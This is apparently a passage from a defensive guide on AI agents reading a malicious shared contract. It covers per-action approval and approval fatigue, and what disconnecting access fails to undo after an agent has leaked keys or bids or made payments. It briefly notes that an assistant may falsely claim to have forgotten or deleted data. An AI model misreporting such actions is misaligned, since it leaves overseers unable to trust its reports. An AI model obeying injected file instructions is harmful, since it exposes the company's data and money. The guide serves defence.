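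Approval for each action lets a person decide just before any harm could occur. ChatGPT's stricter setting for connected apps works this way, as does Notion's check on suspicious links. The manager doesn't need to predict what the contract might cause, because the request shows what the agent is about to do. This approach still works after an unnoticed edit, a break-in or a model update, because it doesn't rely on an earlier approval of the file.

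People read approval requests less carefully as the requests accumulate. If the manager had to approve all 100 weekly uses of the pricing policy, they would probably learn to click without reading. Approving actions also doesn't protect against a misleading summary, because there is no action to approve.

A company can combine the methods according to what the file does. It can reasonably approve a file once if the agent will only read it, approve each version of the few files that give instructions, and approve each payment, outside message and deletion individually. The invoice rule in the Model Spec is more selective, since the agent asks the manager about a payment only when the bank details change.

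### What withdrawing access undoes

If the manager disconnects Google Drive from an assistant, the assistant can no longer search it through that connection. Disconnecting is quick and leaves the files in place for investigators. Removing the assistant's permission to send email or open web pages is just as useful in an emergency, because it blocks one way for data to leave even if nobody yet knows which file was malicious.

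Neither step removes what the agent has already read. The contract's text may still be in an open conversation, so the manager should close that conversation and start a new one. Saved memories, index entries, stored copies and documents drafted from the contract need to be cleaned up separately. The agent may also be able to open the same file another way, for example through a connection an administrator set up for the whole team.

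Removing a person from a shared document has a similar limit. A contractor who loses access can't add more text, but the paragraphs they already wrote remain, and an agent will read them as part of the colleague's file.

Withdrawing trust from a source doesn't recover data the agent has already sent out. If the agent sent an access key to an attacker, the company has to cancel the key and issue a new one. If it leaked a list of rival bids, the company may have to tell the bidders or run the tender again. The company also has to reverse any payments and correct any altered files one by one.

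The manager might ask the assistant to forget the contract. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's current rules forbid a model to claim that it has deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. But a model can break that rule, and it may not be able to see the index or the stored copies. The manager should check the memory settings and the storage account instead of relying on the assistant's reply.
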